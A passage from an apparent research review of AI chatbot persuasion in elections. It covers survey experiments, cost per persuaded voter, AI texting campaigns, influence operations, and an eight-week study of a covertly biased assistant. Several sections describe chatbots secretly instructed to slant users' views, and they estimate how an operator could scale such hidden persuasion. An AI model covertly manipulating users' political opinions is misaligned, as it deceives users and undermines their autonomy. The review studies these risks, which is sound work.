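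When the chatbot argued for Kamala Harris's policies, Trump supporters moved about 3.9 points towards her. In Canada and Poland the effect was about 10 points. One likely reason for the difference is that Americans already knew a lot about Donald Trump, which also made messages about him less persuasive in the 2020 survey experiments. The Massachusetts result fits this explanation. Few voters had a party line to follow on the ballot measure, which would have legalised some psychedelic drugs, and the chatbot moved strong opponents by about 15 points.

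*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that 34% of the American effect remained after roughly 41 days. For the Trump supporters, the remaining effect would be about 1.3 points, close to the immediate effect of a typical 2016 campaign advertisement on opinions of a candidate.

In the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee asked how many people had actually switched sides. Data in the published supplement on whom people would vote for if the election were held that day partly answer this. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose each candidate after talking with that candidate's chatbot than after talking with the rival's.

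| Election | Candidate | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

These differences add the votes a candidate gains from one chatbot to the votes they lose to the other, so they overstate what one campaign could achieve alone. Comparing voters before and after the conversation, the Harris chatbot raised Harris's share by 2.1 points and the Trump chatbot raised Trump's by 1.4.

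The American chatbots won about as many intended votes among a candidate's supporters as among opponents, probably for different reasons. They changed preferences mainly among opponents and raised the likelihood of voting mainly among supporters. Among supporters who had not been certain to vote, talking with their own candidate's chatbot instead of the rival's raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4 to 5 points. The petition experiments found a similar split between changing opponents' minds and getting supporters to act. The effect on turnout is less certain in Canada, where neither chatbot clearly made its candidate's supporters more likely to vote, and in Poland, where only Trzaskowski's did.

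Nobody checked whether participants voted as they said they would. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which makes it hard to predict how well the AI would persuade voters in a real campaign. Knowing this may have weakened the effect, as disclosure did in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. But volunteers may also be easier to persuade than other voters.

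### Chatbots and advertisements in the same experiment

David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than that of traditional campaign advertisements. That comparison relies on advertising experiments with different participants, in different years. A more reliable test randomly assigns people in the same experiment to a chatbot or an advertisement.

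A 2025 study of just over 10,400 people by Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with videos in two experiments and found no advantage for chatbots. The first experiment used a three-minute video of a teacher, which is much longer than a normal advertisement. The second, with 5,267 people, therefore used real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Each advertisement supported lower tuition fees for immigrants without legal status, supported letting transgender people use the bathroom that matches their gender, or opposed a $15 minimum wage. The chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, argued for the same positions.

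A minute of video advertising and a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote 281 words increased support by almost the same number of percentage points. On the five-point agreement scale, the advertising did slightly better, by the equivalent of 1.5 points out of 100 (p = 0.018).

Newer models produced a different result. Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people in 2025. In the first experiment, four of these models raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. The gap is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

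This is the only direct comparison in the 2026 paper. The researchers had planned another on the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. They instead used the advertisement's effect from their 2025 study, which was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' effect was larger than either figure, at 13.6 points, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the adjustment.

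Better models may not explain all the improvement since 2025. The earlier chatbots had long instructions, based on training for human canvassers, to use simple language, listen actively and build rapport. The newer ones had simpler instructions and typically wrote 614 words per conversation. In other experiments, deep-canvassing prompts and short, slow replies made chatbots less persuasive, so Chen and colleagues' older models might have done better with the newer instructions.

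The 2026 paper measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. In the 2025 experiment, the effects of the chatbot and the teacher's video faded to about the same extent over five weeks. Nobody has tested whether the newer models' advantage over advertisements lasts that long.

### Prompts that help one model and hurt another

Chen and colleagues gave half of their chatbots a plain instruction to persuade and gave the other half the information prompt that had worked best in the study of 77,000 people. The table shows their results from November 2025, when each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The figures are percentage-point increases in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

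| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The information prompt nearly halved GPT-5's effect. It also lowered GPT-4.1's effect in the August experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7 points, so the drop is probably not a fluke. The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough that chance could explain them. Claude's first place in the overall ranking depends on the prompts, because GPT-5 was ahead of it when both had the plain prompt.

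With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to do something, such as call their representative. Opinions shifted more in conversations with such appeals, but this does not show that the appeals caused the larger shifts, because a chatbot may make more appeals to people who are already changing their minds.

Facts still seem to matter in conversations about candidates. When Lin and colleagues told their chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland. Removing personalisation made no significant difference. These findings can be consistent with the GPT results, because a chatbot may need some facts to be convincing but not benefit from being told to supply as many as possible. Chen and colleagues add that a ban on facts may make a model worse at conversation in other ways. A campaign would therefore need to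 test its prompts, as it does its advertisements.

### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign can prefer a weaker method if it is cheap enough. In their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one voter as:

**cost per person reached ÷ effect that lasts**

For the lasting effect, the researchers used the 5-percentage-point increase in support for the tuition policy that remained after five weeks. They used advertisements on Meta to recruit people to talk with a chatbot, with and without a $1 reward, and calculated what the same conversation would cost on Prolific. They compared the chatbot with a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip.

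| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta, no reward | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta, $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper because of an assumption about how much of a survey effect remains in real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts what share of a video's survey effect would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the advertisement and assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect.

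If the other inputs stay the same, the advertisement's cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the share of its effect that survives. That is $100 if 1% survives and about $7 at the experts' median of 14%. The advertisement is cheaper than every version of the chatbot if more than about 2% of its effect survives. If only 14% of the chatbot's effect survived too, the chatbot would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter.

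Chen and colleagues defended the low figure by citing the minimal effects of real campaigns and experts' tendency to overestimate persuasion. They also acknowledged that they might be overstating the chatbot's effect, because people on Prolific engaged with it more than people who came through Meta. It is reasonable to discount the chatbot's effect less, since anyone who answers it is giving it some attention, but no evidence supports leaving it undiscounted.

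The cost per persuaded voter also depends on the price of advertising. The figure of $50 per thousand showings came from political practitioners and reflected the expensive 2024 election. Google's own range was $2.70 to $8.10, which would reduce the cost per persuaded voter to between $5 and $16 even if only 1% of the effect remained.

The simulation also counts anyone who comes to support the tuition policy as a persuaded voter, but votes for a candidate would cost more. If the 2.1-point gain in intended votes for Harris faded as quickly as the effect on preference ratings that Lin and colleagues measured, about 0.7 points would remain after six weeks. At the chatbot prices in the table, each vote would then cost roughly $330 to $510.

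Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots would be hard to use at scale whatever their price, because too few people want to talk with one. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the paid invitation had a proper conversation. At that rate, showing the invitation to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people, or one in every 2,300 who saw it.

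Their own figures for YouTube are lower still, with a month-long campaign reaching 42 million viewers and persuading 21,000 of them. The conclusion that advertising scales better therefore holds only if advertisements are assumed to work better than they do in the cost comparison. If 14% of the effect remained, YouTube would persuade about 294,000 people. The Meta figure is probably also too high, because the invitation came from a university, which people may trust more than a campaign.

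### Text messages to voters in 2026

Campaigns already have many voters' phone numbers, so they can start conversations by text without paying for advertisements. A person usually writes the opening message, and an AI chatbot takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

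The best-documented case is from the April 2026 election for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. A group called Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided, offering a virtual assistant to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. More than 1.1 million people received the messages and just over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). That response rate, about 0.9%, is almost the same as the rate for Chen and colleagues' invitation on Meta.

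Other response rates are only slightly higher. Tadepalli cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Subtext, which sells such a service, advertises a 2% response rate to nearly 71,000 texts.

*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports a more optimistic estimate from a partner at another vendor, Vector Political, who said that 5% to 10% of people respond. But the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Both claims could be true if each person received several messages. All of these numbers come from campaigns or vendors, and they count replies, some of which may be complaints, rather than persuaded voters.

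The Wisconsin chatbot would have won few votes even if it had a large effect on the people who replied. The most favourable comparison is the canvassers' flyer in North Carolina, which raised support for a little-known judge by about 9 percentage points. If the chatbot did as well with all 10,000 people who replied, it gained about 900 votes, or one for every 1,200 people texted. Taylor won by a wide margin, so those votes would not have decided the race.

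The opening text, which the AI did not write, could have mattered as much as the conversations. If it persuaded one recipient in 1,000, it gained about 1,100 votes. A vendor that reports only on its conversations leaves out this effect, as well as the opposite effect of irritating people who are tired of political texts.

There seems to be no published randomised evaluation of AI texting in the midterms. One reason may be that the obvious experiment, texting a random part of a list and comparing it with the rest, would need an enormous list. If 1% of recipients reply and the chatbot persuades 5% of them, the effect across everyone texted is 0.05 percentage points. Detecting that reliably in a close race would take about 16 million people in each group.

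It would be better to wait until people reply, then randomly assign them to a persuasive chatbot or one that discusses a neutral topic, as Kalla and Broockman did with canvassers. Detecting a 5-point effect among people who reply would require only about 1,600 people in each group. Defend Our Courts would have had enough replies to do this if a third of those who replied had answered a survey afterwards.

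A related trial was planned for Brazil's October 2026 elections. *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (University of Virginia, 2026) describes a randomised field experiment in which sceptical voters talk with an AI on WhatsApp. The experiment tests whether such conversations can increase trust in the electoral process, not whether they win votes.

### AI in foreign influence operations

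Governments that run covert propaganda also struggle to find willing listeners, but they can post under false identities instead of inviting people to chat. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads. Many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because hardly anyone else was replying.

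Those ratings are good evidence that access to a language model doesn't give a propagandist an audience. But they measure reach, not changes in opinion, and they describe five operations that used the models of 2024, so they don't show how well an operation with a current model would do.

OpenAI can also report only the operations it detects among its own users. A government can run an open model on its own computers without OpenAI seeing it. The recorded operations may therefore be the careless ones. This would bias the record in the opposite direction from publication bias, because the successful operations would be missing. The University of Zurich's AI accounts on Reddit posted for months before the public learned about them, which shows that such accounts can go unnoticed.

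An operation that reached tens of millions of people would be hard to keep secret, even if nobody could prove that an AI had written its posts. A small operation aimed at one profession or one local dispute is much easier to miss. Tadepalli describes a campaign that outsiders did find, in which hundreds of fake accounts argued that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, which is plausible, but nobody has measured their effect.

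### Whether a missing swing shows that AI persuasion failed

Tadepalli argues that if AI campaigning worked, its effect should have been visible in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

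But even successful AI persuasion would probably have been too small to see. By an earlier estimate, television advertisements gain about six votes per $1,000. At that rate, after subtracting the Democrats' share, the Republicans' AI advertisements would have gained them about 900,000 votes, or 0.9% of the vote in an election with 100 million voters. A four-point polling error could easily hide that. Without AI, most of this money would presumably have paid for ordinary advertisements, so AI's added effect would be even smaller.

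The effect of chatbots would be even harder to detect. Suppose campaigns text 50 million voters, 1% reply, and the chatbot permanently persuades 5% of those who do. That would add 25,000 votes, or 0.025% of the 100 million, which is too few to notice in the result. We therefore could not tell from the lack of a swing whether chatbots are less persuasive in real campaigns than in experiments, since low reply rates would be enough to explain it.

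The comparison with polls has other weaknesses. It would miss anyone who changed their mind before the final polls, because those polls would already reflect the change. Polls can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as misjudging who will vote. Republicans might have done worse without their AI advertisements. Most of the spending was on AI-generated advertisements, whereas the experiments with the largest effects tested conversations. Vendors also told Javaid that their clients would rather not say publicly that they use AI to text voters, so the record is incomplete.

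Still, the midterms are evidence against the strongest fears. If AI messages could win over one in ten recipients, 50 million texts would have gained 5 million votes, and campaigns would have had good reason to boast about it. According to Tadepalli, campaigns instead acknowledged that their AI advertisements had not been very effective.

Tadepalli's explanation is that AI can win an argument but cannot make people listen. This fits the reply rates well, but it applies less to an assistant that people already consult every day.

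## Eight weeks of covert persuasion by an everyday chatbot

The operator of an assistant that people already use has a ready audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much such an operator could shift opinion by secretly biasing the assistant. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

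The researchers preregistered the experiment and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot with the hidden bias, and the second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, but then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

Assuming the standard deviation of 30 used earlier, the open conversation moved the third group by about 11 scale points, much like the conversations in the large survey experiments. People could therefore be persuaded about this policy, so fixed opinions don't explain why the covert effect was small.

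The true covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were equally large and everyone answered the final survey, a simple comparison of two groups would have a standard error of about 0.044, and the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would narrow that interval. Even the top of this rough interval is a third of the open conversation's effect. The experiment therefore gives good evidence against a large covert effect but can't measure a small one precisely.

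The comparison may somewhat overstate the open conversation's advantage. That conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect had probably faded little when the researchers measured it, whereas the effect of covert arguments from the first week had weeks to fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, around 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, four times the covert effect instead of more than ten times.

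### Few exposures or weak ones

Everyone in the third group heard the arguments, but someone in the covert group who used the chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets might never have mentioned the policy. The covert effect could therefore be small because people rarely came across the chatbot's arguments, or because they often did but weren't persuaded.

The average effect is compatible with both explanations. The table shows how strong each exposure must have been, in standard deviations, depending on how often people were exposed. It assumes that 80% of an effect carries over from one week to the next, which leaves about 40% after a month.

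| Who met the hidden arguments, and when | Effect per exposure | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One person in ten, once, at the end | 0.34 | 94% |
| Everyone, once, four weeks before the end | 0.083 | 23% |
| Everyone, once, at the end | 0.034 | 9% |
| Everyone, once a week | 0.008 | 2% |

The hidden arguments could have been nearly as persuasive as the open conversation if only a tenth of users ever discussed the policy, but each argument had almost no effect if everyone discussed the policy weekly.

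The figure of 0.034 already combines how often people were exposed to the arguments with how strong the arguments were, so it is enough for estimating what this bias would do to opinion on this policy. Predicting the effect on other subjects requires separating the two factors. If low exposure limited the effect, the same method could work much better on subjects that people raise constantly, such as their health or money. If the arguments were weak, more frequent exposure would increase the effect less.

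Researchers can separate the two explanations because the user raises the subject before the chatbot starts to argue. They can search both the covert and unmodified groups' conversations for each user's first message that mentions the policy, then compare only the users who sent one. The hidden bias can't have influenced that first message, so the comparison remains as fair as the original random assignment. Kalla and Broockman used the same logic when they compared only voters who had come to the door. Comparing users by how often they discussed the policy would be less reliable, since people who often talk about economics may hold firmer views, and people whom the chatbot annoyed may have stopped raising the subject.

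Other experiments suggest that secrecy doesn't explain the whole gap. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost about 30% of its effect when it had to write short, slow replies. In the book-shopping experiment, having to hide its promotion cut a chatbot's effect on choices by about half. If both losses applied to the open conversation's 0.36, about 0.13 would remain, nearly four times what Velez and colleagues measured for eight weeks of covert persuasion. Rare exposure is therefore plausibly part of the explanation. But a hidden argument could also be much less substantial than anything in those experiments, perhaps one sentence in an answer the user wanted for another reason.

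### When the user's own task raises the subject

Covert bias has had larger effects in experiments where people were already working on the subject. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a writing assistant, based on the older model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

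People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue for its side in their posts. Letting the assistant write for them doesn't fully explain this, because they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The slant also affected people who spent four to six minutes on the task, though less than it affected those who hurried.

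Participants' opinions also shifted. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The standardised effects were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, in opposite directions, so having an assistant can't by itself explain the shift.

An effect of 0.2 from one short writing task is about six times the effect of eight weeks with the covert chatbot. Hidden influence can therefore work quite well when the person has to think about the subject. The effect may not last, since Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions in the same session. They also deliberately chose a subject on which most people don't have entrenched views, but the open conversation in the eight-week experiment shows that its participants' views were not very entrenched either.

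A slanted writing assistant may influence people by making suggestions before they have worked out what they think. *Reactive Writers* (2026) drew on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. It found that people spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, often before they had finished forming their own ideas. They then developed ideas that the assistant had introduced. They did not notice the influence, and felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

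A writing assistant supplies an argument that the writer needs and may then put into their own words. When an assistant instead inserts a political aside into an answer about something else, such as a spreadsheet, the user has no use for the argument and can skip it.

### Politically slanted assistants

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested conversations closer to a search for information. They had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats use a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, secretly conservative or neutral. Participants first asked it about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only around 6% asked for the model's opinion.

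The conservative version made both Democrats and Republicans less favourable to policies that liberals usually support, compared with the neutral version. It about quadrupled the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction in both parties. On policies that conservatives usually support, each slanted version moved Democrats in its own direction. The liberal version moved Republicans the same way, while the conservative version did not detectably increase their existing support.

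The liberal version had no extra effect on the policies that liberals support, because the supposedly neutral version had already moved people toward them. So an assistant can influence opinion without anyone planning it. The eight-week experiment would not capture this kind of influence, because it compared people who used a deliberately biased chatbot with people who used an unmodified one, which leaves out any effect the unmodified one had.

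In a second task, participants played a mayor who divides money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a budget, got the assistant's feedback and submitted a final version. After feedback from the conservative assistant, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who got liberal feedback raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's share by 6.6. These are changes from people's first proposals, so they include any effect of simply reconsidering the budget, but most also differed significantly from the changes with the neutral assistant.

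The conservative-slanted assistant talked more about security and the liberal-slanted one more about fairness, but their persuasion techniques were not noticeably different from the neutral assistant's. A check for manipulative tactics would probably miss this kind of bias.

The budget task gave the assistant an unusually good chance to persuade, because every participant had to ask for its feedback and the result had no real consequences for them. The study measured only immediate outcomes, and conversations averaged only five exchanges. The effect sizes are uncertain because the samples were small, with about 50 people per party for each version of the assistant.

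*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), a newer experiment, found that an AI assistant's advice can affect real spending. The researchers surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned some of them to discuss inflation and their finances with the assistant for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. It barely changed how uncertain they were about inflation or how they explained it.

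In the petition experiments, a chatbot also changed what people did without changing their opinions much. A company that wanted its users to spend less, or to buy a particular product, might succeed even if surveys showed no change in their opinions. Velez and colleagues measured attitudes to a policy, so their result provides little reassurance about advice on decisions users are already trying to make.

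### Whether people notice

Hiding a chatbot's bias is of little use if users notice it anyway, but many people miss even a strong bias. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. Only 10% of people who already agreed with that side said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of people with a slanted assistant recognised the bias when the researchers asked about it.

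Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the bias influenced people who noticed it and people who didn't, although they acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect one. Warnings like the one Orchinik and Rand tested are harder to use against a covertly biased assistant, because nobody knows which conversations to add them to.

People may also resist an AI's arguments less than another person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking with a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI had a fixed position, so trying to change it was pointless. The questions were low-stakes,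 and people might argue harder about politics. But the finding makes it less likely that the covert chatbot failed because people dismiss whatever an AI tells them.

### What the result implies for elections

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli made a similar argument about campaigns eight days before they posted their paper. The experiment extends the argument to people who are already talking with an AI, since holding their attention for eight weeks does not necessarily mean they will pay attention to a political argument.

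That is a good reason not to multiply the effect from a survey experiment by the number of chatbot users. It applies less to people who seek out political conversations, such as by asking an assistant to explain the candidates before they vote. For them, the exposure in a survey experiment is fairly realistic, and Fisher and colleagues' results suggest that a slanted answer could influence them.

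The experiment also tested only one policy and one covert method. A bolder operator could have the chatbot bring up the policy or slant a daily news summary, instead of waiting for the user to raise the subject. This would increase exposure, but users would be more likely to notice and leave, and journalists or researchers could more easily catch the operator. Participants also used a chatbot that the researchers had built. People may consult their usual assistant more often and trust it more, although the share of those conversations about economic policy may be no larger.

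People may use an assistant for years, but exposure longer than eight weeks would not necessarily produce a much larger effect. If users encountered the hidden arguments once a week and 80% of the effect carried over from each week to the next, new arguments would soon do little more than replace the effect that had faded. The total would level off at about 0.041 standard deviations.

The total could grow further if some of the effect never fades. If a seventh of each exposure's effect were permanent, as the ten-month follow-up to the expert-persuader experiments might suggest, and the rest faded quickly enough to leave about 40% after a month, the total would reach roughly 0.09 after a year. That is about 2.6 scale points, only a quarter of the open conversation's immediate effect. Reaching it would also require the fiftieth argument to work as well as the first, which seems unlikely once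 users have heard the main points.

Evidence from slanted television news suggests that long exposure can matter. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. But viewers of a news channel are exposed to politics the whole time they watch, while a general assistant may discuss politics with a given user only occasionally.

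Even a shift of 1 percentage point could matter if it occurred across all the users of a popular assistant. The eight-week experiment can't show that such a shift is real, because its result is also compatible with no effect. A simple comparison would need about 13,600 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.034 reliably. A company with millions of users could easily run an experiment that large, and could learn which hidden biases work long before outside researchers did.

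Experiments on individual users can also miss an effect on the people around them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested nine language models that turned people's own texts into social media posts, a kind of help LinkedIn already offers. Most texts about feminism became more favourable to it when Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, rewrote them. This comparison measured changes in the text, not in anyone's opinions. But a slanted assistant can affect what other people read even if its users never change their minds.

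## What the measured effects imply for each threat model

Some threats require a small effect on millions of people and others a large effect on one person, so an experiment that is reassuring about one threat can be weak evidence about another. Most of the large effects also come from studies that paid people to listen. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a revised version of their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

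The table gives the main results in their original units.

| Setting | Outcome | Effect | What remained later | Attention paid for? | Confidence in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government nudges | Taking the desired action | 1.4 percentage points | Does not apply to a single action | No | High |
| Campaign contact near a general election | Choice of candidate | 0.13 percentage points (−0.29 to 0.55) | Too small to track | No | Fairly high that it is small |
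| Deep canvassing on immigration | Policy attitudes | d = 0.11 after a week | d = 0.08 after three to six months | No | Fairly high |
| Television advertising, established brands | Sales | About 1% more if advertising doubles | Included in the effect | No | Fairly high |
| Chatbots on British policies, 2025 | Agreement | 9.4 scale points | 36–42% after a month, for GPT-4o | Yes | High |
| Chatbots in the expert-persuader study | Agreement | 12.9 scale points | 1.9 scale points after about ten months | Yes | High at once, moderate later |
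| Chatbots on tuition fees, 2025 | Support for the policy | 13 percentage points | 5 percentage points after five weeks | Yes | High at once, moderate later |
| Chatbot arguing for Harris | Preference among Trump supporters | 3.9 scale points | About a third after six weeks | Yes | Moderate |
| Chatbots on real petitions | Signatures | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points | The signature stands | Yes | Moderate, because nobody tested a plain request |
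| Chatbot raising money for charity | Share of a £1 bonus donated | 21.3% of the bonus | No detectable effect on a new donation | Yes | High for £1, low for larger sums |
| Covert chatbot, eight weeks | Opinion on one policy | d = 0.034, or 1 percentage point | Already includes some fading | Not for the political argument | High that it is small, low that it is above zero |

The rate for converting d to percentage points may vary even within one experiment. Kalla and colleagues, who ran the eight-week experiment, equate the open conversation's d of 0.36 with 21 percentage points. At that rate, the covert chatbot's d of 0.034 would be 2 points, but they report 1. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the choice of rate doubles or halves any estimate of the number of people changed.

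In the expert-persuader study, 48% of participants who had opposed the position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of humans. Some of these people would have given a different answer the second time without any persuasion, so not all of the 48% can be attributed to persuasion by the AI.

### A texting campaign

Suppose a campaign texts 1,000,000 people and 1.7% reply, the reply rate in one midterm campaign. If 10% to 20% of those 17,000 people stay engaged, the campaign has 1,700 to 3,400 real conversations. Newer chatbots changed support for the tuition policy by about 20 percentage points. If each conversation has the same effect, the campaign changes the opinions of 340 to 680 people. How many of them still hold the new opinion on election day depends on when the campaign sent the texts.

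| Time until the election | Share of the effect that remains | People still changed |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 100% | 340–680 |
| One month | 40% | 140–270 |
| Ten months | 15% | 50–100 |

The one-month and ten-month rates come from experiments that measured average shifts on a scale. Gains in the share of people who hold a view may fade at a different speed, but in the 2025 tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, about 40% of the gain in that share also remained after five weeks.

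The campaign would need to lastingly switch 5,000 people, or 0.5% of those it texted, to close a one-point gap. That would take 62,500 full conversations a month before the election, at least 18 times as many as it gets.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as staying engaged. Tadepalli describes the 10% to 20% as people who stayed for an hour or more, while a vendor gave Javaid the same range for people who exchanged at least ten texts. Conversations in the experiments lasted about ten minutes, so if the one-hour definition is right, many of the other people who replied may have talked for long enough to be affected. If all 17,000 people who replied got the full effect, the campaign would change 3,400 of them. With the vendor's more optimistic reply rate of 5% to 10% and the original engagement rate, it would change 1,000 to 4,000 people.

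Votes for a well-known candidate are much harder to win. At the Harris chatbot's 2.1-point gain in intended votes, the original 1,700 to 3,400 conversations would produce about 36 to 71 votes, even if they took place the day before the election. A group seeking petition signatures would do better. At the rates in the petition experiments, it would get 220 to 670 extra signatures and keep them even if the signers later lost interest.

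Disclosure laws may not change these numbers much. Javaid reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are texting with a virtual assistant. In the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI (difference of 0.00 on a five-point scale, standard error 0.033). The laws could still reduce how many people reply.

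### An assistant with a hidden bias

If the estimate from the eight-week experiment holds, a shift of 1 percentage point among an assistant's 100 million users would amount to 1 million people. The true number could be zero or several million, because the experiment was too small to measure such a weak effect precisely.

An operator who wanted to push everyone in the same direction would probably change fewer people's views. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against each user's existing view, so every user started out disagreeing with it. If half of the assistant's users already agree with the operator, only the other half can switch, and the total falls to 500,000.

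Users who already agree might become more committed, but the evidence for that is weak. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried either to weaken or to strengthen people's political views. Attempts to weaken them reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect.

A shift of opinion on one policy also doesn't necessarily change a vote, and an assistant's users may live in many countries. Still, 500,000 people is at least 700 times the number the texting campaign changes.

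The operator could instead have the assistant argue openly with users who bring up politics. If each such conversation shifted a user's view by 21 percentage points, just under 5% of users would need to have one to produce the same total shift as moving every user by 1 point. If only 40% of the open conversation's effect remained after a month, about 12% of users would need to have one for the totals to match at that point.

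Some voters already start these conversations themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one who asked Claude how to help stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member, Nithya Raman. The example shows that an operator who slanted such answers would not need to pay for anyone's attention. It isn't evidence of bias, because the voter asked for tactical advice.

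Without a deliberate slant, the effect may be negligible. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models explicitly told to argue for a side persuaded people, while models answering as usual had no detectable effect. The estimate for the usual answers was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be of interest. This finding conflicts with the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, in which a supposedly neutral model moved people towards liberal policies, so the influence of ordinary answers may depend on the model and the subject.

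### Why reach can outweigh persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, a co-author of several of the large chatbot studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers pay too much attention to how persuasive a message is. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

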